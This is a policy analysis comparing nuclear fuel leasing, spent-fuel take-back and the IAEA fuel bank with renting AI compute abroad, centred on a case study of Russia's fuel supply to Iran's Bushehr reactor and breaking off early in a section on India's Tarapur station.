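# Fuel leasing, spent-fuel take-back and fuel banks as models for remote access to AI compute

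## How a state can receive fuel or compute without the means to make it

Fuel leasing, spent-fuel take-back and fuel banks supply a country's nuclear power reactors while the nuclear industry's most sensitive plants stay elsewhere. Under a lease, a supplier provides reactor fuel and either keeps ownership of it or must remove it after use. Take-back is the return of used fuel to the supplier's country. A fuel bank is a reserve for customers whose ordinary supply has failed. Supplier governments favour these arrangements because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make the explosive material for a nuclear bomb, and a country with a dependable source of fuel has less reason to build such plants.

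A related problem arises with the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, above all to China. But customers anywhere can use chips without holding them, by renting their computing power over the internet through cloud services (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, has proposed that the United States rent AI chips to China in this way instead of selling them. This would resemble a fuel lease in that the customer receives fuel or computing power while the supplier keeps the means to produce it. How close the resemblance is depends on what each customer ends up holding.

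### From ore to spent fuel

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a brochure by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, describes the steps in order. Miners extract uranium ore, mainly in Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia. The ore contains between 0.03% and 20% uranium. A mill, usually near the mine, crushes the ore and treats it chemically to produce yellowcake, a powder that is more than 80% uranium.

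Most reactors cannot run on yellowcake. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or atoms of the same element with different weights. A reactor's heat comes mainly from splitting uranium-235 atoms, and most nuclear power plants need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Raising that share is called enrichment. A conversion plant first turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, then push the heavier atoms towards the wall, so that gas richer in uranium-235 can be drawn off. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and packs them into long metal tubes. The fuel spends three to six years in the reactor, and the operator replaces 25 to 30% of it about once a year.

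Spent fuel comes out of the reactor so hot and radioactive that operators keep it under water for the first few years. According to the IAEA, it is 96% uranium, 3% waste and 1% plutonium, which forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. The owner can store the spent fuel and eventually bury it, or send it for reprocessing, which chemically separates the plutonium and remaining uranium from the waste.

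Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce material for a weapon. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can continue to the much higher concentrations that a bomb needs, so a country's enrichment capacity largely determines its "breakout time", the minimum time it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Reprocessing yields plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. A country that has a reactor but neither kind of plant can't enrich its fresh fuel further or extract the plutonium from its spent fuel. The fresh fuel is low-enriched uranium, which by definition contains less than 20% uranium-235 and would need more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

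Suppliers therefore sell reactors and fuel fairly freely but keep the two sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing, to themselves. Economics helps them do this. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International points out that a single enrichment or reprocessing plant can meet a significant fraction of world demand, so most countries have no commercial need for their own. Only Russia and France offer reprocessing to foreign customers on a commercial scale, and the magazine could name only one current customer without plans for its own reprocessing, the Netherlands.

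Reprocessing technology is easier to obtain than enrichment technology, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts whom the IAEA's director general asked in 2004 how states might share fuel-cycle services. Withholding reprocessing plants therefore gives less protection than withholding enrichment plants, so somebody has to watch the spent fuel itself, which is the case for taking it back.

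### What the treaty promises

Refusing to supply these plants is in tension with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the agreement on which non-proliferation rests. The treaty, opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the weapon states promised to work towards disarmament, and Article IV protects civilian use. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in line with their duties not to spread or acquire weapons. The second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

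The treaty article on the right to peaceful nuclear energy mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. According to *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the treaty's wording, the drafters knew of both and left them out on purpose. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) argues that the treaty creates no explicit right to any particular technology but generally allows enrichment and reprocessing under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for detecting diversion to weapons. American officials told other delegations the same during the negotiations, and repeated it to the US Senate in 1968. The IAEA expert group went at least as far as Goodman, who might be expected to take a supplier's view after thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department. The group found that a party that honours its non-proliferation duties faces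 no legal barrier to running the whole fuel cycle at home, and that a binding rule to the contrary would change the bargain of the treaty.

The remaining dispute is narrower than the slogans on either side suggest. Part of it concerns states that have broken their safeguards obligations, most notably Iran, which claims enrichment as a right. Pandey (2026) describes that claim as an irritant to the treaty since the 2000s. Goodman holds that secret nuclear work destroys the presumption of peaceful purpose on which the permission depends. The rest of the dispute concerns supply, because developing countries have argued that the "fullest possible exchange" entitles them to fuel-cycle technology. The negotiating record counts against them, since several delegations proposed amendments that would have spelled out such rights and the conference did not adopt them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an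 association of exporting states, accordingly applies stricter controls to enrichment and reprocessing than to other nuclear trade, and the treaty does not forbid this.

A supplier may therefore refuse to sell the plant, but it has no legal ground for telling a compliant state not to build one. It has to make imported fuel attractive enough that the state chooses not to build. The same negotiating record weakens the customer's position, because the rejected amendments would also have created obligations to supply nuclear fuel. A state that gives up enrichment in exchange for deliveries has no general treaty right to them, only the rights in its contracts and agreements.

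When President George W. Bush offered reliable fuel in 2004 to countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing, some suspected an attempt to take away their right to these technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *NPT 40 Years Later and Beyond* lists three motives for keeping that right: national pride, distrust of the fuel supply, and the wish to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon. A better fuel contract can address the distrust, but it does very little about pride and nothing about the wish for a weapons option.

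### Sale, lease, take-back, bank

The contracts differ in who holds title to the fuel, where it sits and who can stop the supply.

In a sale, the customer becomes the owner of the fuel. The fuel stays in the customer's country before, during and after use, and so does the plutonium in the spent fuel. The seller can withhold the next delivery but has no claim on what it has already delivered. Fuel is usually supplied this way, and customers can have many suppliers to choose from. The IAEA expert group found that one Finnish power plant had, within two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment services from three companies.

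In a lease as the group described it, the supplier's government licenses a fuel company to export fresh fuel and announces at the same time what will happen to the fuel after use. Once the spent fuel has cooled, it returns to the country of origin, which owns it, or goes to a third state or shared storage site under a deal that the IAEA arranges. The fuel still spends years on the customer's territory. A supplier can end the arrangement by cancelling the next shipment, but the effect is delayed because a reactor that replaces about a quarter of its fuel each year keeps running for a while on what it has. The customer can limit the disruption further by leasing from several suppliers, so that a failure by one affects only part of a reload.

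Take-back is the part of the lease that matters most for proliferation, and it doesn't strictly require the supplier to keep title to the fuel. A supplier can sell fuel outright and still commit to collecting it after use. The Russian contract for Iran's Bushehr reactor, for example, provides for the spent fuel to leave the country. The expert group judged that leasing fuel and taking it back avoids most proliferation risks. "Most" seems right because the spent fuel sits in the customer's cooling pond between unloading and departure, and the supplier's legal ownership would not physically prevent a government from keeping it. The group worried more that the supplier might not take the fuel back, since few electorates want another country's nuclear waste. It considered the whole arrangement moot without an ironclad guarantee of removal.

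A fuel bank is a reserve for when normal supply fails. The group sorted such guarantees by who provides them: enrichment companies that hold capacity in reserve, governments that jointly promise access, or the IAEA, which might own the material or only arrange for supplier states to provide it. Since 2019 the IAEA has operated a bank in which it owns the low-enriched uranium, a plant in Kazakhstan stores it, and an eligible state whose supply has collapsed can buy some. The IAEA is in effect a seller of last resort, and its conditions replace those of a supplier government. The bank gives the customer a second source of fuel but does not deal with spent fuel.

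### Buying a chip, renting it, asking a question

Compute here means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the use of that capacity for a time. A compute customer can be in any of three quite different positions.

A customer that buys a chip can run any program on it, move it or resell it. After delivery, the seller has little influence beyond repairs and the next generation of hardware. An export control on sales therefore requires a government to decide whether to allow a shipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) contrasts this with limits on remote access, which require a government to manage the accumulation and use of computing power over time.

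The industry calls rented compute "infrastructure as a service". The provider keeps the hardware and meters its use. According to *Software-Defined Cloud Computing* (2014), the customer receives virtual machines, which behave like computers of its own, and manages the operating system and everything installed on top. The customer therefore chooses what to run. It can train its own AI model on the rented chips and download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The provider can end access at any moment, but it can't retrieve a file that the customer has already copied.

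A customer that only queries a model gets much less. This is "software as a service". *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020) describes it as an arrangement in which the provider installs and operates the application and the user reaches it through a browser or a programming interface. The customer receives only the model's answers, and the chips and weights stay with the provider.

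Arrangements for renting chips also differ in where the chips are located. In supplier-hosted compute, the chips are in the supplier's country and foreign customers use them over the network. In third-country compute, they are in a country that is neither the supplier's nor the customer's. In supplier-operated compute abroad, they are in the customer's country, but the supplier's companies run them.

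Location matters because governments claim authority on more than one ground. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the territorial principle, under which a state governs what happens on its soil, from the nationality principle, under which it governs its own companies wherever they work. Under both principles, the supplier's government can claim authority over supplier-hosted compute. When the supplier operates compute abroad, the host government can claim authority on territorial grounds and the supplier's government on grounds of nationality. If a local firm operates a site in a third country, the supplier's government may have no authority through the operator.

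Authority over a data centre is often split between the host state and the operator's home state. In a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because they include planned sites, use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, stop in the third quarter of 2024 and lack an identified operator for 36% of the value. Even where the home state has a legal claim over the operator, its control depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host government lets it.

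### Leased fuel or imported electricity

The two supply chains line up as follows, loosely in places.

| Nuclear | Compute | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | An enrichment plant can make bomb material directly. A chip factory makes chips, and somebody must still train a model on them. |
| Reactor fuel | AI chips | A reactor uses up its fuel in three to six years. A chip performs the same work again and again. |
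| Electricity | Computing time | Electricity is the same for every buyer. Computing time can leave the buyer with a trained model. |
| Spent fuel | Used chips | Spent fuel contains plutonium that the fresh fuel did not. A used chip contains nothing new. |

People who compare chip rental with fuel leasing often have supplier-hosted compute in mind, where a foreign customer remotely uses chips in an American data centre. This is closer to importing electricity from a reactor across the border, because a fuel lease puts the fuel in the customer's country. A country that imports electricity receives no uranium and has no spent fuel to return, so it avoids both take-back and the political difficulty that the expert group considered the weak point of leasing. Inspectors also have no material to count there.

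A supplier of remote compute also has much more control over its customers than a supplier of leased fuel does. Fuel already in the reactor gives the customer months or years to find another source. A renter of chips loses access when the provider closes the account, just as an importer of electricity loses power when the exporter opens the switch. The renter also cannot stockpile computing time as a utility can stockpile fuel. If distrust of supply makes states want their own enrichment plants, it should influence compute customers more, because they have less to fall back on.

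Supplier-operated compute abroad is the better match for leased fuel. The hardware sits on the customer's territory and the supplier's companies keep control of it by contract, but the customer's government could in principle seize it. Who owns the chips, who guards them and what happens to them when the contract ends are therefore relevant questions. The match is imperfect because a customer normally runs its own reactor on leased fuel, whereas the supplier runs the machines in these data centres. Third-country compute is like electricity that a state generates from imported fuel and sells to a neighbour. The fuel supplier's contract is with the state that has the reactor, and whether the supplier has any say over the neighbour depends on the terms of that contract.

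Published comparisons between compute and uranium draw different parallels. The fullest is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It compares uranium mining, which turns ore into yellowcake, with chip fabrication, which turns raw materials into chips. It then compares enrichment, which turns yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium, with training, which uses the chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and open to monitoring, and their products have both safe and harmful uses. Some steps of chip production have a single supplier, while the dual-use nuclear goods under international control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

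Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear analogy is inexact. Strictly, they note, data is the material and a chip is where it is processed, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips also emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up, a limit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats. Released model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, whereas anyone with moderate skill who obtains the weights can skip the expensive training.

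Their diagram appears again in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), but other writers map the two chains differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens chip manufacture to enrichment and proposes treating finished chips like enriched uranium, which is close to the table above. All of these comparisons concern which physical input is scarce, countable and worth controlling. Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), likewise finds that writers who borrow from fissile-material control concentrate on the chip supply chain. The uranium comparison was not designed to answer questions about supply contracts, such as who keeps title, who must take the goods back and what a customer can do after a cut-off.

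The comparison of rented compute to imported electricity is weaker when the customer trains a model. If training corresponds to enrichment, a foreign customer that rents chips for training is buying an enrichment service. It sends in its own material, pays for the use of the supplier's machines and takes the product home, much as the Finnish utility did with its uranium. But an enrichment company decides how far to enrich, and an inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in each cylinder. A cloud provider can see how many chip-hours a customer uses, on what type of chip and how the chips are connected. Sastry and colleagues suggest using these indicators to check large customers, but no instrument can determine from them what the finished model can do. Imported electricity is therefore a fair description of compute for a customer that queries a model or runs small jobs, but it becomes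 less accurate as the rental approaches the size of a frontier training run.

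## Bushehr: Russian fuel supplied and taken back

Iran's only nuclear power plant is at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf. Russia finished building it and supplies its fuel, which Iran has agreed to return after use. According to Crail's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*, American officials described the plant from 2005 as a model for Iran's nuclear programme. Russia supplied the fuel after long delays, but there is no documented case of Iran returning spent fuel, and by March 2026 about 210 tonnes had accumulated at the plant.

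### Ten years to agree on a return

The German company Kraftwerk Union began two reactors at Bushehr in 1975 and abandoned them after the 1979 revolution, when the new government stopped paying. Iraqi aircraft later bombed the site repeatedly. In 1995 Russia contracted to complete one reactor for about $800 million, using its own VVER-1000 design of about 1,000 megawatts. The contract did not require Iran to return the spent fuel, according to Moss (2002), who wrote for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona.

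Officials on both sides nevertheless talked as if they had settled the matter. In May 1995 an Iranian nuclear official promised that the fuel would go to Russia. "We don't have any use for it," he said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Regime Vows to Send Spent Fuel to Russia*. Seven years later, a Russian government document leaked to Greenpeace showed that the two countries had no agreement on the spent fuel. Dawn's *Russia to take back N-waste from Iran* reported a Russian deputy minister's reply that the agreement on the plant already contained a return provision. That seems doubtful, because in August 2002 his ministry, Minatom (later succeeded by the state corporation Rosatom), drew up a separate return agreement, asked Iran to sign it, and announced that Russia would deliver no fuel until Iran did.

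The United States did not want the reactor built, arguing that the project would give Iran expertise and technology useful for a weapons programme. In October 2002 it reportedly offered to consent to a larger Russian business, importing other countries' spent fuel, if Russia dropped the project. Minatom hoped to earn $20 billion by 2020 from importing 20,000 tonnes of this fuel. It needed American consent because the United States had supplied most of the fuel and kept a veto over where it went. The State Department valued the offer at potentially more than $10 billion, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Russia turned it down, which Moss attributes to Russian mistrust after earlier American promises went unfulfilled.

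The Americans' fallback position, stated that July, was that they would stop objecting in public if Russia reduced the risks, for instance by requiring the spent fuel's return. This gave Russia a further reason to insist on a signature. In late December 2002 the Russian minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, settled terms for the next ten years' spent fuel. Kucia explains in *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* that he did not sign them because other Russian ministries still had to review the text. Rumyantsev hoped to sign within a month, but it took more than two years.

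Digges (2005), also writing for Bellona, reported on the day of the signature that the two governments still disagreed about who should pay for the return. They kept the cost confidential, but Minatom's plan to import 20,000 tonnes for $20 billion suggests a price of $1 million a tonne. A reactor like Bushehr's discharges roughly 20 tonnes a year, so at that price the return would cost about $20 million a year, or more than $200 million for the fuel now at the plant. By comparison, the whole reactor contract was worth $800 million.

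Rumyantsev and Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the fuel agreement at Bushehr on 27 February 2005. DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005) described the return condition, which Tehran had at first rejected, as a concession to Western concerns. A State Department spokesman would not say whether Washington approved, but the Bush administration did not criticise the deal publicly. Crail dates the end of American opposition to the plant to this agreement.

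### From Novosibirsk to Zheleznogorsk

The agreement provided for ten years of fuel, with the first delivery about six months before the reactor started. A factory in Novosibirsk made the first load of 163 fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that fill the reactor core) and 17 spares. The uranium in them ranged from 1.6% to 3.62% uranium-235, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008).

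IAEA inspectors checked and sealed the fuel containers before delivery. The assemblies then stayed under IAEA seal in a store at the plant until the operator loaded them into the reactor. Inspectors normally return every quarter to verify the fuel in the store, the reactor and the cooling pool. Spent fuel stays in the pool until it is cool enough to transport. It is then meant to go to Zheleznogorsk, a closed city in Siberia, which had Russia's only store for spent VVER-1000 fuel when the two governments signed their agreement.

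Estimates of how long the spent fuel would have to cool before its return differed from the beginning. A Russian government expert assumed two years, which put the first return in 2011 at the earliest. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement* reports that other Russian officials had told their American counterparts the fuel would have to stay in Iran for three to five years.

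The arrangement is a lease only if Russia owns the fuel while it is in Iran, and there is little public evidence on that. The Media Line reported at the time that IRNA, Iran's official news agency, called the contract a sale of nuclear fuel on condition that Iran return it after use. In their 2005 descriptions, Russian and American officials mentioned supply and return but not Russian ownership in between. The most reasonable reading is that Iran buys the fuel and agrees to return it. But IRNA might have had political reasons to call it a sale, so the contract itself could still show that Russia kept ownership.

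The answer makes little difference to proliferation risk. Either way, the fuel is in an Iranian pool under Iranian guard, and Russia's practical means of enforcement is to withhold the next delivery.

### Why the fuel came late

Russia had the first load ready to ship in April 2005, two months after the signature. The first containers reached Iran on 16 December 2007 and the last on 28 January 2008. Successive schedules for the plant had slipped like this:

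| Schedule | Fuel | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|
| As of December 2002 | Loading in December 2003 | June 2004 |
| As of February 2005 | Delivery in mid-2006 | Late 2006 |
| As of September 2006 | Delivery by March 2007 | September 2007 |
| What happened | Delivery from December 2007, loading from August 2010 | 2011 |

Russia and Iran explained the delays differently, and both changed their explanations. In 2006 Russian officials cited technical problems. Aghazadeh agreed but also called the Russian contractor incompetent. In 2007 Russia said Iran was behind on its payments, and Iran replied that Russia was giving in to Western pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*.

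*Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* reports that American and European officials also suspected Moscow of slowing the work to put pressure on Tehran, which was then resisting international demands to stop enriching uranium. A senior American official had said in February 2005 that Russia had "made it clear" it would not complete the reactor until Iran met its international obligations. The Russian government never officially made that link. Its nuclear chief, Sergei Kiriyenko, said in September 2006 that there would be no obstacles as long as the plant itself broke no non-proliferation rules. When the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Russia sought an exemption that allowed work on Bushehr to continue.

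Both explanations may be partly true, but the events of December 2007 fit a commercial dispute better. On 13 December the Russian contractor announced that the two sides had agreed on a schedule for finishing the plant, and the first fuel arrived three days later. Iran had not stopped enriching, and Aghazadeh was calling for an increase from 3,000 centrifuges to 50,000. If Russia had withheld the fuel to change this policy, it released the fuel without getting what it wanted. Russia did obtain additional written guarantees that Iran would use the fuel only at Bushehr, and the Russian foreign ministry said it hoped Iran would now suspend enrichment. President Bush likewise said that a country with Russian fuel had no need to learn how to enrich.

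Russia did succeed in using the fuel as leverage to get Iran to sign the spent-fuel return agreement. Before 2005 it said openly that it would deliver nothing until Iran signed. That demand was specific, and Iran could meet it with a modest concession. Giving up enrichment would have been a much larger concession, and Russia never publicly made it a condition of delivery.

Iran still depended on Russia after the first delivery. The fuel stayed under seal for two years and eight months, until loading began on 21 August 2010, because the plant still needed Russian engineers to finish it. In February 2011 engineers had to remove the fuel because of worn internal parts. Russia blamed Iran's insistence on keeping outdated equipment, according to Oneindia's *Russia delivers Iran 30 tonnes of nuclear fuel* (2011). Iran's parliament opened an investigation into the delays, and Iranian officials called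 Russia an "unreliable partner", according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Fuel Reloaded at Iran Plant* (2011).

A state that can enrich uranium can still depend on the company that designed its fuel. Iran could not simply have used its own enriched uranium, because Rosatom owns the specifications for the fuel assemblies, and a Russian diplomat said in 2009 that he doubted Rosatom had shared them. Five days after loading began, Iran's new nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced a proposal for a joint company that would make part of the fuel in Iran under a Russian licence.

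The dispute also shows why customers distrust supply contracts. When a supplier blames unpaid bills or faulty parts, the customer struggles to prove that the real reason is political. Iran accused Russia of political motives for years, and the record still does not settle whether it was right.

### How much plutonium stays in Iran

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives the weight of the first load as 82 tons in its profile *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. The core holds 163 of the 180 assemblies, so about 74 tons would have gone into the reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rosatom's current head, Alexei Likhachev, gave a similar figure in 2026, with 72 tonnes of fuel in the reactor and 210 tonnes of used fuel on site.

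If Bushehr replaces the usual 25 to 30% of its core each year, the yearly reload would be 18 to 22 tonnes. Plutonium makes up about 1% of spent fuel, so each year's discharge would contain roughly 180 to 220 kilograms of it. These are estimates from general reactor practice, but they match the stock on site. The 210 tonnes there would come from about ten to twelve reloads, which is plausible for a reactor that started in 2011. Russia delivered a larger amount, 30 tonnes, in May 2011, but the reactor was only just starting up, so that delivery is a poor guide to its annual needs.

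In June 2003 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a congressional committee that five to six years of operation at Bushehr could give Iran enough material for "over 80 nuclear weapons". He assumed that Iran would leave the NPT and that it had a reprocessing plant. The fuel now there comes from about twice as much operation.

Other experts consider this plutonium a poor route to a bomb. Crail notes that reactors of this type do not normally produce plutonium suited to weapons. The operator could improve its quality by unloading the fuel very early, but inspectors would notice the shutdown. In The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, also judges weapons use highly unlikely, because of the plutonium's quality and because Iran would need a complex plant to extract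 it.

Iran has no known reprocessing plant, though it carried out laboratory experiments in separating plutonium in the 1990s. Inspectors could once have determined whether such work had resumed, but in June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said that the agency could no longer do so for the three sites it used to monitor, including the laboratory that had hosted the experiments. The risk at Bushehr is therefore remote, but it could change. As long as the spent fuel stays in the country, the main thing Iran would still need is a reprocessing plant.

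Take-back is meant to limit this risk by keeping the stock small, but it cannot reduce it to zero. If fuel needs three to five years to cool, the most recent three to five reloads are always in the pool. At Bushehr, that means about 55 to 110 tonnes of spent fuel containing 550 to 1,100 kilograms of plutonium, even if every shipment leaves on time. If cooling took only two years, as the Russian expert estimated, around 40 tonnes would still be in the pool. Moss objected to the deal in 2002 on the grounds that up to three years in the pool gave Iran ample time to extract plutonium.

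The gap results from physics, so no contract can close it. A return agreement can only limit what a government could seize to the last few years' worth of fuel, rather than the output of the reactor's whole life. During the cooling period, protection comes from IAEA inspectors, who can detect a diversion but cannot physically stop one.

### No documented return

Russian officials have repeatedly said that Bushehr's spent fuel will return to Russia. The country's nuclear agency promised that it definitely would, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia guarantees repatriation of spent fuel from Bushehr NPP* (2007). TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements* reported that in April 2015 a Rosatom spokesman recalled experts' worries about Iran extracting plutonium, but said that "all worries were gone" after the 2005 protocol.

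The amount of spent fuel at the plant suggests that the shipments never began. Gorchakov points out that 210 tonnes is about what a VVER-1000 would have discharged since 2011, and concludes that the fuel has accumulated in Iran despite the agreement. His conclusion rests on a single official figure and a rough estimate, so a small shipment could have gone unnoticed, but not a regular programme of returns. Even on the longest estimate of the cooling time, about 100 tonnes were ready to ship by early 2026, so regular returns would have left no more than about 110 tonnes at the plant.

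The recent wars do not explain this, because the first fuel to leave the reactor would have finished five years of cooling by about 2018, seven years before the fighting began. The unresolved question of payment is a more likely cause. Limited storage in Russia may be another, since Digges wrote in 2005 that the country was barely managing the 15,000 tonnes of spent fuel it already had. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

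Few of those involved had a strong reason to insist that the spent fuel be returned. Russia would have had to take the waste, and either Russia or Iran would have had to pay to transport it. The United States had already dropped its opposition in exchange for the promise of return. Russia could have refused to reload the reactor until some of the old fuel left, as it had refused to deliver the first load until Iran signed the take-back agreement, but it went on supplying fuel.

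Russia has also supplied fuel for longer than the ten years in the original agreement. In November 2026 the plant resumed operation after another delivery of fuel, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid*. Kucia says the return terms settled in 2002 also covered ten years of spent fuel, so it is unclear what obligation applies to fuel the reactor has discharged since about 2021.

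There are signs that the spent fuel will stay even longer. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, under the title *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to this text, inspectors prepared in October to verify Bushehr's spent fuel before it moves to a new dry storage facility, a move they expect in 2027. Dry stores can hold fuel for decades once it has cooled in water. The text does not give the location, but if the store is in Iran, as seems likely, the country is preparing to keep the fuel well beyond the cooling period.

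The agreements Russia and Iran signed in November 2014 for eight more units repeat the promise in broader terms. Russia is to make fuel for the units throughout their working lives and take the spent fuel back for reprocessing and storage. Two of them are under construction at Bushehr. World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran’s Bushehr units 2 and 3* reported that the reactor for the first was more than 60% complete in spring 2026. If all eight units operated and each discharged as much as the existing one, Iran would produce well over 150 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and a failure to return it would matter far more.

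Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, writes that take-back makes Russian reactors especially sought after because customers expect to be rid of their waste. The United States, Britain and France cannot easily match the offer, since none of them has chosen a site for a permanent repository for its own waste. Importing spent fuel was controversial in Russia too. Minatom had to fight the Duma, the lower house of parliament, over the legislation, but thought the effort commercially worthwhile. Rose Gottemoeller, then at the Carnegie Endowment, told Moss that Minatom would earn more over time by supplying and collecting fuel than by selling fuel-cycle technology. At Bushehr, however, Russia gained most of the benefit when it promised to take the fuel back. Washington dropped its objections and Russia kept its contract, although collecting the spent fuel, the costly part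 of the bargain, was still years away.

A supplier of AI chips would face a similar problem if it placed them in a customer's country and promised to remove them when the contract ended. Used chips need no cooling period before shipping, but somebody would still have to pay for the removal and enforce it, long after governments had relied on that promise to approve the deal.

### The plant in two wars

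Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in the June 2025 war, but Bushehr was undamaged. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of that month but carried out two inspections at the plant on 27 and 28 August (IAEA, 2025).

The war that began on 28 February 2026 came much closer to the plant. On 3 March Likhachev said that Rosatom had lost contact with Iran's nuclear authorities and that work at the site had stopped. By then Rosatom had evacuated 94 people and 639 of its staff remained, according to *Russia, Iran* (2026), a bulletin from the risk-intelligence company RANE. Two weeks later a projectile struck about 350 metres from the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 4 April another strike hit the plant's protective perimeter and killed an employee. Likhachev said in Report's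 *Likhachev* (2026) that buses carrying 198 staff left for the Armenian border about twenty minutes later.

A ceasefire took effect on 7 April, after four strikes near the plant. Scientific American warned that damage to the cooling pools could release radioactive caesium into the Gulf, which supplies fish and drinking water to millions of people. This danger would have been smaller if the older half of the spent fuel had gone to Siberia, because much less radioactive material would have been within range of the missiles.

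Russia kept its role at the plant through the war, although its workforce there shrank drastically. In the spring, only about 20 Rosatom employees were at the construction site. By late October, 142 were working on construction and 50 on maintenance, and Likhachev wanted to reach 700 if the military situation allowed, according to Prime's *"Росатом" планирует наращивать присутствие сотрудников на АЭС "Бушер"* (2026). The operator refuelled the existing reactor, completed repairs with Rosatom's help and reconnected it to the grid on 24 November.

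Inspections at Bushehr also resumed, with IAEA inspectors there from 1 to 3 June and again in September and October. In November Russia read the IAEA's board a joint statement in which Russia, China and Iran said that Iran had authorised every inspection planned at the plant in 2026. They presented this as proof of Iran's commitment to its safeguards obligations (72news.ru, *Иран допустил все инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС «Бушер» в 2026 году*, 2026).

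Inspectors had no access to any Iranian facility other than Bushehr, and the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran argues that attacks and threats have made normal inspections impossible. That is hard to reconcile with its cooperation at Bushehr, which had come under attack in the spring. It also doesn't explain why Iran kept inspectors out of the ten other declared facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the 2025 strikes.

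Russian involvement may be part of the reason. The plant cannot run for long without Russian fuel and engineers, and Russia has always defended the project by citing its IAEA safeguards, so excluding the inspectors would embarrass Iran's only supplier. A simpler explanation is that Iran has little to hide at a power station that runs on sealed and counted foreign fuel. Either way, the foreign supply has helped keep inspectors at Bushehr, where they can still count the spent fuel that Russia has not collected.

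## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan and the cut-offs it insures against

Iran accused Russia for years of delaying fuel for the Bushehr power station for political reasons, but never proved it. The United States clearly had political reasons when it stopped fuelling India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, after India tested a nuclear device and refused to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The IAEA later set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for states that fear losing their supply over politics. But its rules would have excluded India, and there is no record of any state drawing on it.

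### How Tarapur lost its supplier

The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) includes the thirty-year agreement on the Tarapur nuclear power station that the United States and India signed in August 1963. The United States would sell India all the enriched uranium that the station's two American-built reactors needed, and India would use no other fuel in them. India would own the fuel it bought but could hold no more than one full load, plus whatever the two governments considered necessary for continuous operation. India therefore depended on one supplier and had little room to build up a stock in case that supplier failed.

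India saw one advantage in this exclusivity. It did not want to accept inspections merely because it had bought American reactors, so it put on record that the inspections at Tarapur were there because of the American fuel. It could later argue that they should end when the fuel supply ended.

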